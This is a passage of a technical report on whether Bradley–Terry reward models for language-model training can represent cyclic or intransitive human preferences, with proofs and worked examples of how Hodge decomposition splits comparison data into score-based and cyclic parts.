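# Can Bradley–Terry reward models represent cyclic human preferences, and can Hodge decomposition detect them?

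## Paired comparisons, scores and preference cycles

A paired comparison is a judgment between two things, such as which of two players won, which of two wines tastes better, or which of two chatbot answers is more useful. The Bradley–Terry model uses a collection of these judgments to give every item a single score, and predicts each comparison from the difference between two scores. Ernst Zermelo worked the model out for chess in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists many of its uses since then, including in college sports, journal citations and animal behavior. Developers of language models use it to build reward models, which learn from people's choices what counts as a good answer.

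Scores rank items in a single order, but a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can represent this cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Training starts from a prompt and two responses to it. In *Lecture 2* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert uses the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater, either a person or another AI system, marks the better response.

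The reward model has to predict such choices. Developers usually make one out of an existing language model: they take off the layer that produces words and put in a layer that produces one number at the end of the response. The language models underneath range from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). The number is the score, and the Bradley–Terry formula connects it to the rater's choice:

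P(i beats j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here s(i) is the score of response i, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the data can determine scores only up to an additive constant, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In a reward model, the score also depends on the prompt, so the same sentence may score high as an answer to one question and low as an answer to another.

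Training looks for the network parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the sum into a loss to minimize. Each comparison adds

loss = −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected))

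The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to 1 − σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The change is therefore large for pairs the model gets badly wrong and almost zero for pairs it already predicts with confidence. If raters disagree about a pair, their effects on the scores cancel when the predicted probability of each choice equals the share of raters who made it. Scores can always match those shares for a single pair, but may not be able to when the same scores must fit several pairs.

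OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors and collected comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. A rater ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A person who has to rank nine responses cannot report a cycle, even if they would have given cyclic answers when asked about each pair separately. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone now trains on pairs, with each judgment reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

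To train the language model, developers have it write responses, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more frequent. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps the language model close to its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the known solution to this trade-off, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(s/β), where s is the response's score, and rescales the results to sum to one.

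Training can turn a modest lead in the score into near-exclusive use of one response, and any error in the scores grows in the same way. If the starting model writes two responses equally often and raters prefer the first by two to one, the first response's score is 0.69 higher. With β at 0.5, the trained model writes the first response four times as often as the second. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 1,024 to one. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that does without a separate reward model, has the same issue, since Raheja and Pochhi show that its loss comes from the same Bradley–Terry formula. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes the single score as the standard interface, but criticizes it for squeezing varied preferences into one number.

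### Log odds and the comparison graph

The Bradley–Terry formula is simpler when written in log odds. If p is the probability that i beats j, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 1/2 has log odds of 0, 2/3 has 0.69, and 3/4 has 1.10. Reversing the pair changes only the sign, so if A beats B with log odds of 1.10, then B beats A with log odds of −1.10. Under the model, the log odds that i beats j equal i's score minus j's score.

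In the Bradley–Terry model, score differences add up along a chain of comparisons. Suppose A beats B three times in four and B beats C two times in three, giving odds of 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so A must beat C with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7 or about 86%. The score differences are the log odds, which add up to 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79. Scores of 1.79 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three probabilities.

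We can draw such data as a comparison graph, in which the points are items and an edge joins two items if someone compared them. In the example, the edges A–B and B–C form an open chain, and scores can match any log odds on those two edges. Adding the edge A–C closes the chain into a loop. The third comparison can now disagree with the other two, and whether scores can match the data depends on the sum of the log odds around the loop. If a dataset has only one pair for each prompt, each prompt's graph has two points and one edge, so it has no loop in which a preference cycle could appear.

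### Where a circle of choices comes from

Suppose a set of comparisons puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Very different facts about the raters can produce this result, and writers often use the word "cycle" for all of them.

A single rater may consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi give the usual explanation, which is that the rater judges each pair by a different quality, such as accuracy for A and B, brevity for B and C, and tone for C and A. Psychologists have disputed how often people behave like this since Amos Tversky's experiments of 1969. People who face the same choice twice often answer differently, so one cyclic set of answers may be only a slip. Tversky therefore proposed defining a preference by the probability of a choice rather than by a single answer. In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered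 Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals was lacking.

A group can produce a circle although nobody in it does. The classic case, known as Condorcet's paradox after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, needs three raters:

| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
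| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| All three | none | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

If raters are split equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, each rater is consistent, but the pooled probability, which is the win probability for a pair averaged over all raters, is 2/3 for A over B, 2/3 for B over C and 2/3 for C over A. A cycle in which each item beats the next more than half the time is called a majority cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) covers the general case, in which the three groups can differ in size. A beats B with probability one minus the second group's share, B beats C with one minus the third's, and C beats A with one minus the first's, so the cycle persists as long as no group reaches one half. For example, shares of 40%, 35% and 25% give pooled probabilities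 of 65%, 75% and 60%. If one group exceeds one half, its ranking becomes the majority ranking.

A reward model normally has to fit the pooled probability, because the loss does not depend on which rater made which choice. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define preference this way, as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. They add that this average can be cyclic even when no individual's preferences are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes further and denies that pooling recovers any neutral "human preference". On that view, the fitted score reflects a rule for combining people's votes, and the rule depends partly on which comparisons the developers collected.

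Chance alone can also produce a cycle. In the earlier example, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and A, B and C have scores of 1.79, 0.69 and 0. With one vote per pair, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7, or 1/14. The opposite cycle has a probability of 6/7 × 1/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/14. One in seven sets of three votes is therefore cyclic, even though the underlying preferences are not. With 25 votes per pair, the chance of a cycle among the majorities falls below one in a thousand. But if all three responses are equally good, a quarter of such triples show a cycle for any odd number of votes per pair, because one response has to win each pair. In that case, more votes only make the winning margins smaller as a proportion of the votes.

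In a Bradley–Terry model, the two circles are equally likely whatever the scores. Hamilton and colleagues trace this rule back through the literature and show that it leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Condorcet's three raters break the rule. If a new rater is drawn at random for each pair, the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has a probability of 8/27, while its reverse has a probability of only 1/27. A strong lean in one direction is a sign that the circles come from something other than chance under a Bradley–Terry model.

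The remedy also depends on what causes the cycle. More votes will reveal that a cycle arose by chance, but will only confirm one that comes from majority voting. Separate scores for each rater, or for each group of like-minded raters, can represent everyone in Condorcet's case, but not a rater whose own choices are cyclic. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a method for cleaning up AI judges' comparisons that assumes cycles are mostly random error. It acknowledges that the method may discard valid information when the cyclic preferences are genuine.

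### Stochastic transitivity

A majority cycle is the most visible way for comparisons to defy scores, and it is not the only one. Statisticians grade the orderliness of choice probabilities by three conditions. Each applies whenever i beats j and j beats k at least half the time:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least as often as in the closer of the other two contests.
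- Strong stochastic transitivity: i beats k at least as often as in the more lopsided of the other two contests.

The weak condition rules out majority cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes it as the minimum requirement for any overall ordering. The Bradley–Terry model implies the strong condition. If i scores at least as high as j, and j at least as high as k, then the score gap between i and k is at least as large as each of the other two gaps, and a larger gap means a higher probability that the higher-scoring item is preferred.

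The model asks for more than the strong condition, however. Keep A over B at 3/4 and B over C at 2/3, and let the third probability vary:

| A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | no | no | no |
| 60% | yes | no | no | no |
| 70% | yes | yes | no | no |
| 80% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 86% (6/7) | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only the first row contains a majority cycle, and only the last row fits the model. The rows in between have a clear best, middle and worst item, but no scores reproduce their probabilities. Ordinary disagreement among raters is enough to produce such a case. If Condorcet's three rankings have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the majority order is A, B, C. A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C 94% of the time, but A does so only 60% of the time.

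The first question is whether a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent cyclic human preferences, including these milder failures as well as outright cycles. Proofs can settle it, and they come first. The second question is whether Hodge decomposition can detect such preferences. This method splits comparison data into a part that score differences explain and a cyclic remainder. After the proofs, the report explains the method with worked numbers and analyzes what a reward model learns when the remainder is not zero. It then turns to evidence from data, starting with the statistical tests needed to distinguish a real remainder from chance, followed by human choices, the verdicts of AI judges, and training experiments with models that include a cyclic part.

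## Proofs: when one score per response can reproduce the comparisons

The cycle sum is the total of the log odds met in going once round a loop of the comparison graph. For the loop from A to B to C and back to A, it is the log odds that A beats B, plus the log odds that B beats C, plus the log odds that C beats A. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states exactly what scores require of these sums:

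Scores that reproduce every win probability exist if and only if every cycle sum is zero. The scores are then unique up to an additive constant.

The theorem assumes that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, and that every win probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If all raters agree on a pair, its log odds are infinite, and no finite scores can match them.

### Proof of the cycle-sum theorem

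Suppose that scores reproduce all the probabilities. The log odds on each step of a loop are then the score of the item the step leaves minus the score of the item it reaches. A trip round the loop leaves and reaches each item on it once, so when the log odds are added up, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the total is zero.

Now suppose that every cycle sum is zero. To find the scores, we pick any item as the root and give it a score of 0. We then pick a spanning tree, which is a set of edges that connects all the items without closing a loop. Exactly one route along the tree leads from each item to the root, and the item's score is the sum of the log odds along that route. If a tree edge joins two items, their routes differ only by that edge, so their scores differ by its log odds, as the model requires.

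The scores also fit every edge outside the tree. If such an edge joins i and j, going from i to j along it and returning through the tree makes a loop, so the log odds along the whole trip sum to zero. Score differences add up along the tree, so the return trip contributes s(j) − s(i). The log odds that i beats j must therefore equal s(i) − s(j).

The scores are unique up to an added constant. If two sets of scores both reproduce the data, they have the same difference across every edge, so the gap between the two sets is the same at neighboring items. Since the graph is connected, the gap is the same for all items.

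The pooled probabilities of 2/3 from Condorcet's three raters fail the test. Each step round the circle has odds of 2 to 1 and log odds of ln 2, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or 2.08. If A's score is 0, the first two comparisons put B at −0.69 and C at −1.39, so A should beat C 80% of the time, but in the data A beats C only a third of the time. Exponentiating the cycle sum gives 8, the ratio between the earlier probabilities of 8/27 and 1/27 for the two directions of the circle.

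Counting parameters shows how restrictive the theorem's condition is. If raters compare every pair of n responses, there are n(n−1)/2 probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 free parameters to fit them, since one score can be set to zero. Each edge outside the spanning tree adds one equation that the data must satisfy.

| Responses | Probabilities | Free scores | Equations to satisfy |
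|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 28 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 4,851 |

If every pair has been compared, checking triangles is enough, because the spanning tree can join the root directly to every other item, and each remaining edge then forms a triangle with the root.

Probabilities that don't come from scores will almost never satisfy 28 equations exactly. A result of "not representable" is therefore easy to get, and it doesn't by itself show how closely scores can approximate the probabilities.

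### Getting every majority right

A developer who only wants to pick the better of two responses needs scores that put the majority's choice higher, but not exact probabilities. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle. They assume no particular formula linking scores to probabilities, so the result covers every model that gives each response one score.

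We already know that a majority cycle rules out such scores. For the converse, suppose there is no majority cycle. We start from any response and keep moving to one that beats the current one. We can never return to an earlier response, since that would complete a majority cycle, so we must eventually reach a response that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

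Liu and colleagues also show that checking triples is enough to tell whether a majority cycle exists. Suppose the shortest majority cycle has more than three members, and call its first, second and last members F, S and L, so that F beats S and L beats F. If L beats S, removing F leaves a shorter cycle. If S beats L, then F, S and L form a cycle of three. Both cases contradict the choice of the shortest cycle, so it must have three members.

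Scores can agree with every majority and still be far from reproducing how often each response wins. In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but raters easily notice what separates B from C and barely notice what separates A from the other two. With one choice of the constants, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Every majority is correct, so scores that rank A first, B second and C third agree with all of them. But the log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, so the cycle sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. That is almost as large as the sum for Condorcet's circle, and a Bradley–Terry fit to these data wrongly ranks B above A.

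Reinforcement learning needs more than the right order in any case, because it also depends on the size of the score gaps.

A cycle sum of zero also does not guarantee that the scores measure only quality. Xing models the log odds as attention times the true difference in value, plus a default leaning. If attention is equal for all pairs, it only rescales the true values, so scores can still represent them. Scores can also represent the default leaning if it is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, as with a steady liking for familiar formats. Every cycle sum is then zero, and the reward model learns the liking for familiar formats as if it were part of the answer's quality.

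### How consistent raters produce a nonzero cycle sum

Averaging over raters alone can violate the theorem's condition, even if every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model and all broadly agree. Suppose half the raters see a large difference between A and B and none between B and C, while the other half see none between A and B and a large one between B and C. The table gives win probabilities, with log odds in brackets.

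| Raters | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cycle sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 95.3% (3) | 50% (0) | 95.3% (3) | 0 |
| Second half | 50% (0) | 95.3% (3) | 95.3% (3) | 0 |
| Pooled | 72.6% (0.976) | 72.6% (0.976) | 95.3% (3) | −1.05 |

Nobody in either half prefers B to A or C to B. The pooled data have the clear order A, B, C and even satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley–Terry scores reproduce them. If A beats B 72.6% of the time and B beats C 72.6% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, but the true figure is 95%.

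This happens because pooling averages probabilities, while scores add up in log odds. Log odds of 0 and 3 average 1.5, but the corresponding probabilities, 50% and 95.3%, average 72.6%, which has log odds of only 0.976. Disagreement about a pair pulls its pooled log odds towards zero. The two halves disagree about A and B and about B and C, so the log odds for those pairs shrink, while the log odds for A and C, where the halves agree, stay the same.

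Two groups of equal size can never produce a majority cycle in this way. If x and y are the two groups' score differences between a pair of responses, the average of σ(x) and σ(y) exceeds one half exactly when x + y is positive. The majority therefore prefers the response with the higher total score across the groups, and totals cannot form a cycle. Three equal groups can produce a cycle if they hold Condorcet's three rankings. When each group scores neighboring responses 3 apart, the pooled probabilities are 64% for A over B, B over C and C over A. With gaps of 1 the cycle remains, but each majority falls to 53%.

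### Larger networks, other formulas and direct preference optimization

The proof allows each response any score, so a larger network cannot get around it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error on this basis. A network may represent two different responses identically and so lose information about them, which a better network can fix. But even if every response has a distinct representation, no scores can fit comparisons with a nonzero cycle sum. Greater capacity may even expose cycles, because a network that cannot distinguish any responses treats every pair as a 50% contest, which leaves no cycles in the data.

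More comparisons do not help either, since they only measure the same probabilities more precisely.

Replacing the logistic function works in some cases. Fang and colleagues describe a family of models that use some other increasing function to turn a score difference into a probability. The best known is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the bell curve. All of these models imply strong stochastic transitivity, so none can represent a majority cycle, or even the milder failures in which A beats C less often than A beats B. The two halves of raters above do satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and a function that turned a gap of 1 into 72.6% and a gap of 2 into 95.3% would fit them exactly with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The bell curve predicts only 89% for A over C, barely better than the logistic function's 88%. A function chosen to fit one triple would also have to fit all the others.

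Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but Xing notes that it keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and reward differences. The score has only moved. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy for the score gives

s(i) = β ln(π(i) / π₀(i)) + a constant,

where π₀(i) is the probability of response i before training and π(i) the probability after it. Direct preference optimization puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response still has one number, so the differences cancel round every loop, whatever probabilities the language model assigns.

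### Why differences between prompts are no obstacle

People may prefer a short answer to one question and a long answer to another. This is not a cycle, and a reward model can represent it because its scores depend on the prompt. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own comparison graph, and every loop lies within one prompt. The theorem applies to each graph separately. A network may still be too small to fit the scores for every prompt, but in that case a larger one does help.

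Chatbot Arena scores language models rather than individual responses. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives each model one score for all prompts. Suppose voters rank three models A > B > C for code, B > C > A for translation and C > A > B for poetry. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the models form a Condorcet cycle even though all voters agree about every prompt. Xing mentions this ambiguity in a study of Arena votes, which pool many prompts as well as many people. A cycle among models on such a leaderboard therefore doesn't prove that there is a cycle among responses to any single prompt.

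### A condition on how the dataset was made

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, address the same question, starting from the dataset of chosen and rejected responses. Their condition is that, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent, so one could produce the data by drawing the chosen response from a distribution p₊ and, separately, the rejected one from a distribution p₋.

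Under this condition, a Bradley–Terry model always fits. The data contain "i chosen, j rejected" with probability p₊(i)p₋(j), and "j chosen, i rejected" with probability p₊(j)p₋(i). The odds that i beats j are the ratio of the two:

p₊(i)p₋(j) / (p₊(j)p₋(i)) = [p₊(i)/p₋(i)] / [p₊(j)/p₋(j)]

The odds that i beats j are p₊/p₋ for i divided by p₊/p₋ for j, so the score of a response is ln(p₊/p₋). Suppose A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the chosen responses, and 20%, 30% and 50% of the rejected ones. Then A beats B and B beats C with odds of 2.5 each, and A beats C with odds of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

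Condorcet's circle violates the condition. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, each response makes up a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones. Independence would then make the two responses in any pair equally likely to win. But when A is chosen, the rejected response is B twice as often as C.

Conversely, Pukdee and colleagues prove that if a Bradley–Terry model fits the win probabilities, then some dataset with independent choices has the same win probabilities. The actual dataset need not be independent. They suggest that the model may be unsuitable when the chosen and rejected responses are strongly dependent, for example because someone wrote the chosen one by editing the rejected one. Such dependence is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model fails. If each prompt has only one original and one edited version, and the edited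 version wins nine times in ten, a score gap of 2.20 fits perfectly because the graph has no loop.

A developer can also create independence deliberately, by taking chosen responses from a good generator and rejected ones from a bad generator. Scores will then fit the data whatever people would have preferred, so the fit does not rule out cyclic preferences among actual raters.

### Majority cycles among many responses

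Liu and colleagues prove that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of responses to a prompt, n, grows. They assume a fixed panel of at least three raters, each of whom independently draws a strict ranking of all n responses. In one version of the theorem, all n! rankings are equally likely, which voting theorists call impartial culture. The probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

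For three raters, we can prove this by dividing the n responses into n/3 separate triples. The raters can rank a triple in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, so each triple is cyclic with probability 1/18. The triples are independent, so the probability that none is cyclic is (17/18)^(n/3), which approaches zero as n grows.

The same calculation shows how little the conclusion implies about the number of cycles:

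| Responses | Chance of at least one majority cycle | Expected share of triples that are cyclic |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 9 | at least 16% | 5.6% |
| 30 | at least 44% | 5.6% |
| 100 | at least 85% | 5.6% |
| 300 | at least 99.7% | 5.6% |

The chance of finding a cycle somewhere rises because there are more places to look. The share of triples with a cycle never moves.

Impartial culture is also an extreme assumption, because it means that the population as a whole prefers no response to any other. The title of Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman's paper, *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, states their finding, but the finding cannot extend to populations like Condorcet's that already contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which some responses are better. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater fills each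 place in the ranking, from first to last, by drawing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must all lie between two fixed positive limits. Cycles again become almost certain, but the constants now depend on the limits and on the number of raters. If the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, the proof guarantees an even chance of a cycle only at about 29,000 responses with three raters, and about 17 million with five. The true chance will be higher than this crude bound, but even 29,000 is far more answers than raters are asked to compare for one prompt.

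The raters in the second version follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which makes the result hard to read as a verdict on reward models. Each rater puts response i above response j with probability w(i)/(w(i) + w(j)), where w is the weight, so the logarithm of the weight serves as the score. Scores can therefore represent the population perfectly, and cycles arise only because a small panel is an imperfect sample of it. For three responses with weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three raters has a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 less than once in a thousand. The probability of a cycle approaches 1 as responses are added for a fixed panel, but approaches 0 as raters are added for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights.

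If the developer wants to represent only the panel's members, their cycles are real. If the members stand in for millions of users, as contractors usually do, the cycles in this theorem are sampling error. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman drew attention to this distinction between majorities in a sample and majorities in the population it represents in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*.

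A population has a genuine majority cycle only when its members' rankings occur in certain proportions. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a majority cycle. This figure is not an effect of small panels, but it assumes that all combinations of shares are equally likely, and there is no reason to expect that of real opinions.

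Cycles can become more common while getting smaller. Under impartial culture, the chance that a triple is cyclic rises to 8.8% as the panel grows, while the majority margins shrink toward zero. With 10,000 raters, the typical vote is within about half a percentage point of an even split, and typical cycle sums are around 0.02, a hundredth of Condorcet's 2.08. A model that gave every response the same score would predict these vote shares almost perfectly.

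A long cycle is also not necessarily a serious one. *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture* (2026) cites a 1981 proof that, with many voters and a growing number of alternatives, a single majority cycle through all the alternatives becomes almost certain. But one reversed majority is enough to create such a cycle. Suppose that 100 responses have a clear order from best to worst, and that every majority follows it except that the last response beats the first. The cycle then runs through all 100 responses, yet scores can still get 4,949 of the 4,950 majorities right.

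Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorems that models trained with a reward model will fail to represent human preferences effectively. Their proofs show only that, under these assumptions, no scores will get every majority right. They acknowledge that raters typically rank only a few responses, and they leave open how large the resulting error is. It can be small. In one of their examples, three responses form a majority cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and a fourth response beats each of them with between 51% and 53%. No scores can get all six majorities right, but scores can correctly rank the fourth response first, and a model that gave all four the same score would be off by at most four percentage points on any pair.

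## The method: how Hodge decomposition splits comparison data

The cycle-sum theorem establishes only whether some set of scores reproduces all the win probabilities. In *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) proposed a method that also measures how far the data are from the best-fitting scores and shows which pairs deviate. It splits the comparisons into a gradient part, which score differences explain, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. It then divides the cyclic part into curl and harmonic parts. The names come from physics, where the same mathematics separates the part of a flow that runs downhill from the part that swirls.

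### Numbers on the edges

Each edge of the comparison graph gets two numbers. Y(i,j) is the log odds that i beats j, so Y(j,i) = −Y(i,j). The weight w(i,j) is the number of times raters compared the pair, so a pair with 500 votes counts for more than a pair with five. If one response wins every vote, its log odds are infinite. Xing avoids this by adding half a win to each side, so ten wins out of ten count as 10.5 to 0.5, with log odds of 3.04.

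The method uses three operations, which have the same names as their counterparts in calculus:

- The gradient turns scores into numbers on edges: (grad s)(i,j) = s(i) − s(j).
- The divergence adds up one item's results: (div Y)(i) = Σ w(i,j) Y(i,j), summed over every item j that raters compared with i. It is positive if the item's wins outweigh its losses.
- The curl is the cycle sum of a triangle: (curl Y)(i,j,k) = Y(i,j) + Y(j,k) + Y(k,i). It exists only where raters compared all three pairs.

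Jiang and colleagues define the gradient with the opposite sign, so in their paper a positive number on the edge from i to j means j is ahead. The results are the same.

### Finding the scores

The method chooses the scores whose differences come closest to the data, by weighted least squares:

minimize Σ w(i,j) [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j)]², summed over all edges.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives one linear equation per item:

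Σ w(i,j) [s(i) − s(j)] = Σ w(i,j) Y(i,j), summed over the items j compared with i.

The left side is the divergence of the fitted score differences, and the right side is the divergence of the data. The fitted differences can therefore differ from the data on individual pairs, but these errors must cancel out for each item. If the graph is connected, the equations determine the scores up to an additive constant, which we can fix by making the scores sum to zero.

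If raters compared every pair equally often, an item's score is the sum of its log odds against all the others, divided by the number of items, with no system of equations to solve. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same formula, applied to votes instead of log odds, gives the Borda count, a classic voting rule.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with log odds of 1 (a win rate of 73%), and all three beat D with log odds of 2 (88%). A's log odds are 1 against B, −1 against C and 2 against D. They add up to 2, and dividing by four, the number of items, gives A a score of 0.5. B and C also get 0.5, and D gets −6/4, or −1.5.

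| Pair | Data | Gradient part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C over D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The cyclic share is 3/15, or 20%. The scores correctly put D last, but they tie A, B and C, even though raters have a clear favorite in each pair of these three.

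Bradley–Terry training minimizes a logarithmic loss instead of a squared error. It gives the same scores in this example because A, B and C are in symmetrical positions, but when the data have a cyclic part, its scores generally differ somewhat from the least-squares scores.

When the data have a cyclic part, the scores can also depend on which pairs raters compare and how often. Without a cyclic part, scores can reproduce the data exactly, and they come out the same however often raters compare each pair. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove this for Elo, the chess rating system, which fits the Bradley–Terry formula one game at a time. Their proof uses schedules without loops, and the circle of A, B and C shows how such schedules can change the scores. If raters never compare C with A, the scores are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for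 C. If they never compare A with B instead, B comes first and A last.

### Why the squared sizes add up

Let R be the cyclic part, Y − grad s. The data and the gradient part have the same divergence at every item, so R has a divergence of zero everywhere. Now multiply the gradient part by the cyclic part on each edge, apply the weights, and add up the results:

Σ w(i,j) [s(i) − s(j)] R(i,j) = Σ s(i) (div R)(i) = 0.

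The sum on the left runs over edges, and the middle sum runs over items. To get from the first to the second, we collect all the terms that contain s(i). They add up to s(i) times the divergence of R at i, which is zero.

The gradient and cyclic parts are orthogonal, like two perpendicular lines, because their products sum to zero. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared size of the data equals the sum of the two parts' squared sizes, as in 15 = 12 + 3, so the cyclic share lies between 0 and 1. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) note in *The Network HHD* that the size of the cyclic part is also the distance from the data to the nearest dataset that scores can reproduce.

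Strang and colleagues explain the two parts through betting on a tournament. In the gradient part, a bettor can't profit by betting on a loop, because its two directions are equally likely, as in any Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic part has no favorites, because each player is as likely to beat all its opponents as to lose to all of them. In the cyclic part of the four-item example, A beats B 73% of the time, loses to C 73% of the time and is even with D, so it is as likely to win all three contests as to lose all three.

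### Curl and harmonic parts

The simplest cyclic pattern is a triangle loop, which has the same number t on the edges from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and zero on all other edges. If the weights differ, each of the loop's three edges has t/w instead, where w is that edge's weight. The curl part is the sum of triangle loops closest to the data, again found by least squares. The harmonic part is what remains after subtracting the gradient and curl parts. It has zero divergence at every item and zero curl on every triangle.

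These parts are orthogonal too. Multiplying a triangle loop by the harmonic part edge by edge and summing gives t times the harmonic part's sum round that triangle, which is zero. The same calculation with the gradient part also gives zero, because score differences cancel round any loop. Lim (2015), in *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, shows that the decomposition requires only linear algebra and the fact that the curl of a gradient is zero.

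In the example with D, the cyclic part is a single triangle loop, so all of it is curl. Now suppose raters compare four items only around a square, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log odds of 1. Every item has one win and one loss of the same size, so all four scores are equal, the gradient part is zero and the cyclic share is 100%. Nobody has compared A with C or B with D, so the graph contains no triangles and the cyclic part is all harmonic.

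Suppose raters also compare A with C and split evenly. The new edge has log odds of 0, so the scores stay equal, the squared size of the data stays at 4, and the cyclic share stays at 100%. But the graph now has two triangles, and the original square is the sum of a loop of size 1 around each. One loop runs from A to B to C and back to A, and the other from A to C to D and back to A. They cross the edge between A and C in opposite directions, so they cancel there. The whole cyclic part is now curl, and the harmonic part is zero.

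So a single tied comparison has changed the label from harmonic to curl without changing anyone's preferences about the other pairs. Lim gives the same square as a common pitfall, because a physicist would expect a flow around it to have curl. Strang and colleagues object to defining curl only on triangles, because the curl is then zero even if each item in the square beats the next 99% of the time. They prefer to count loops of every length. Both definitions produce the same total cyclic part.

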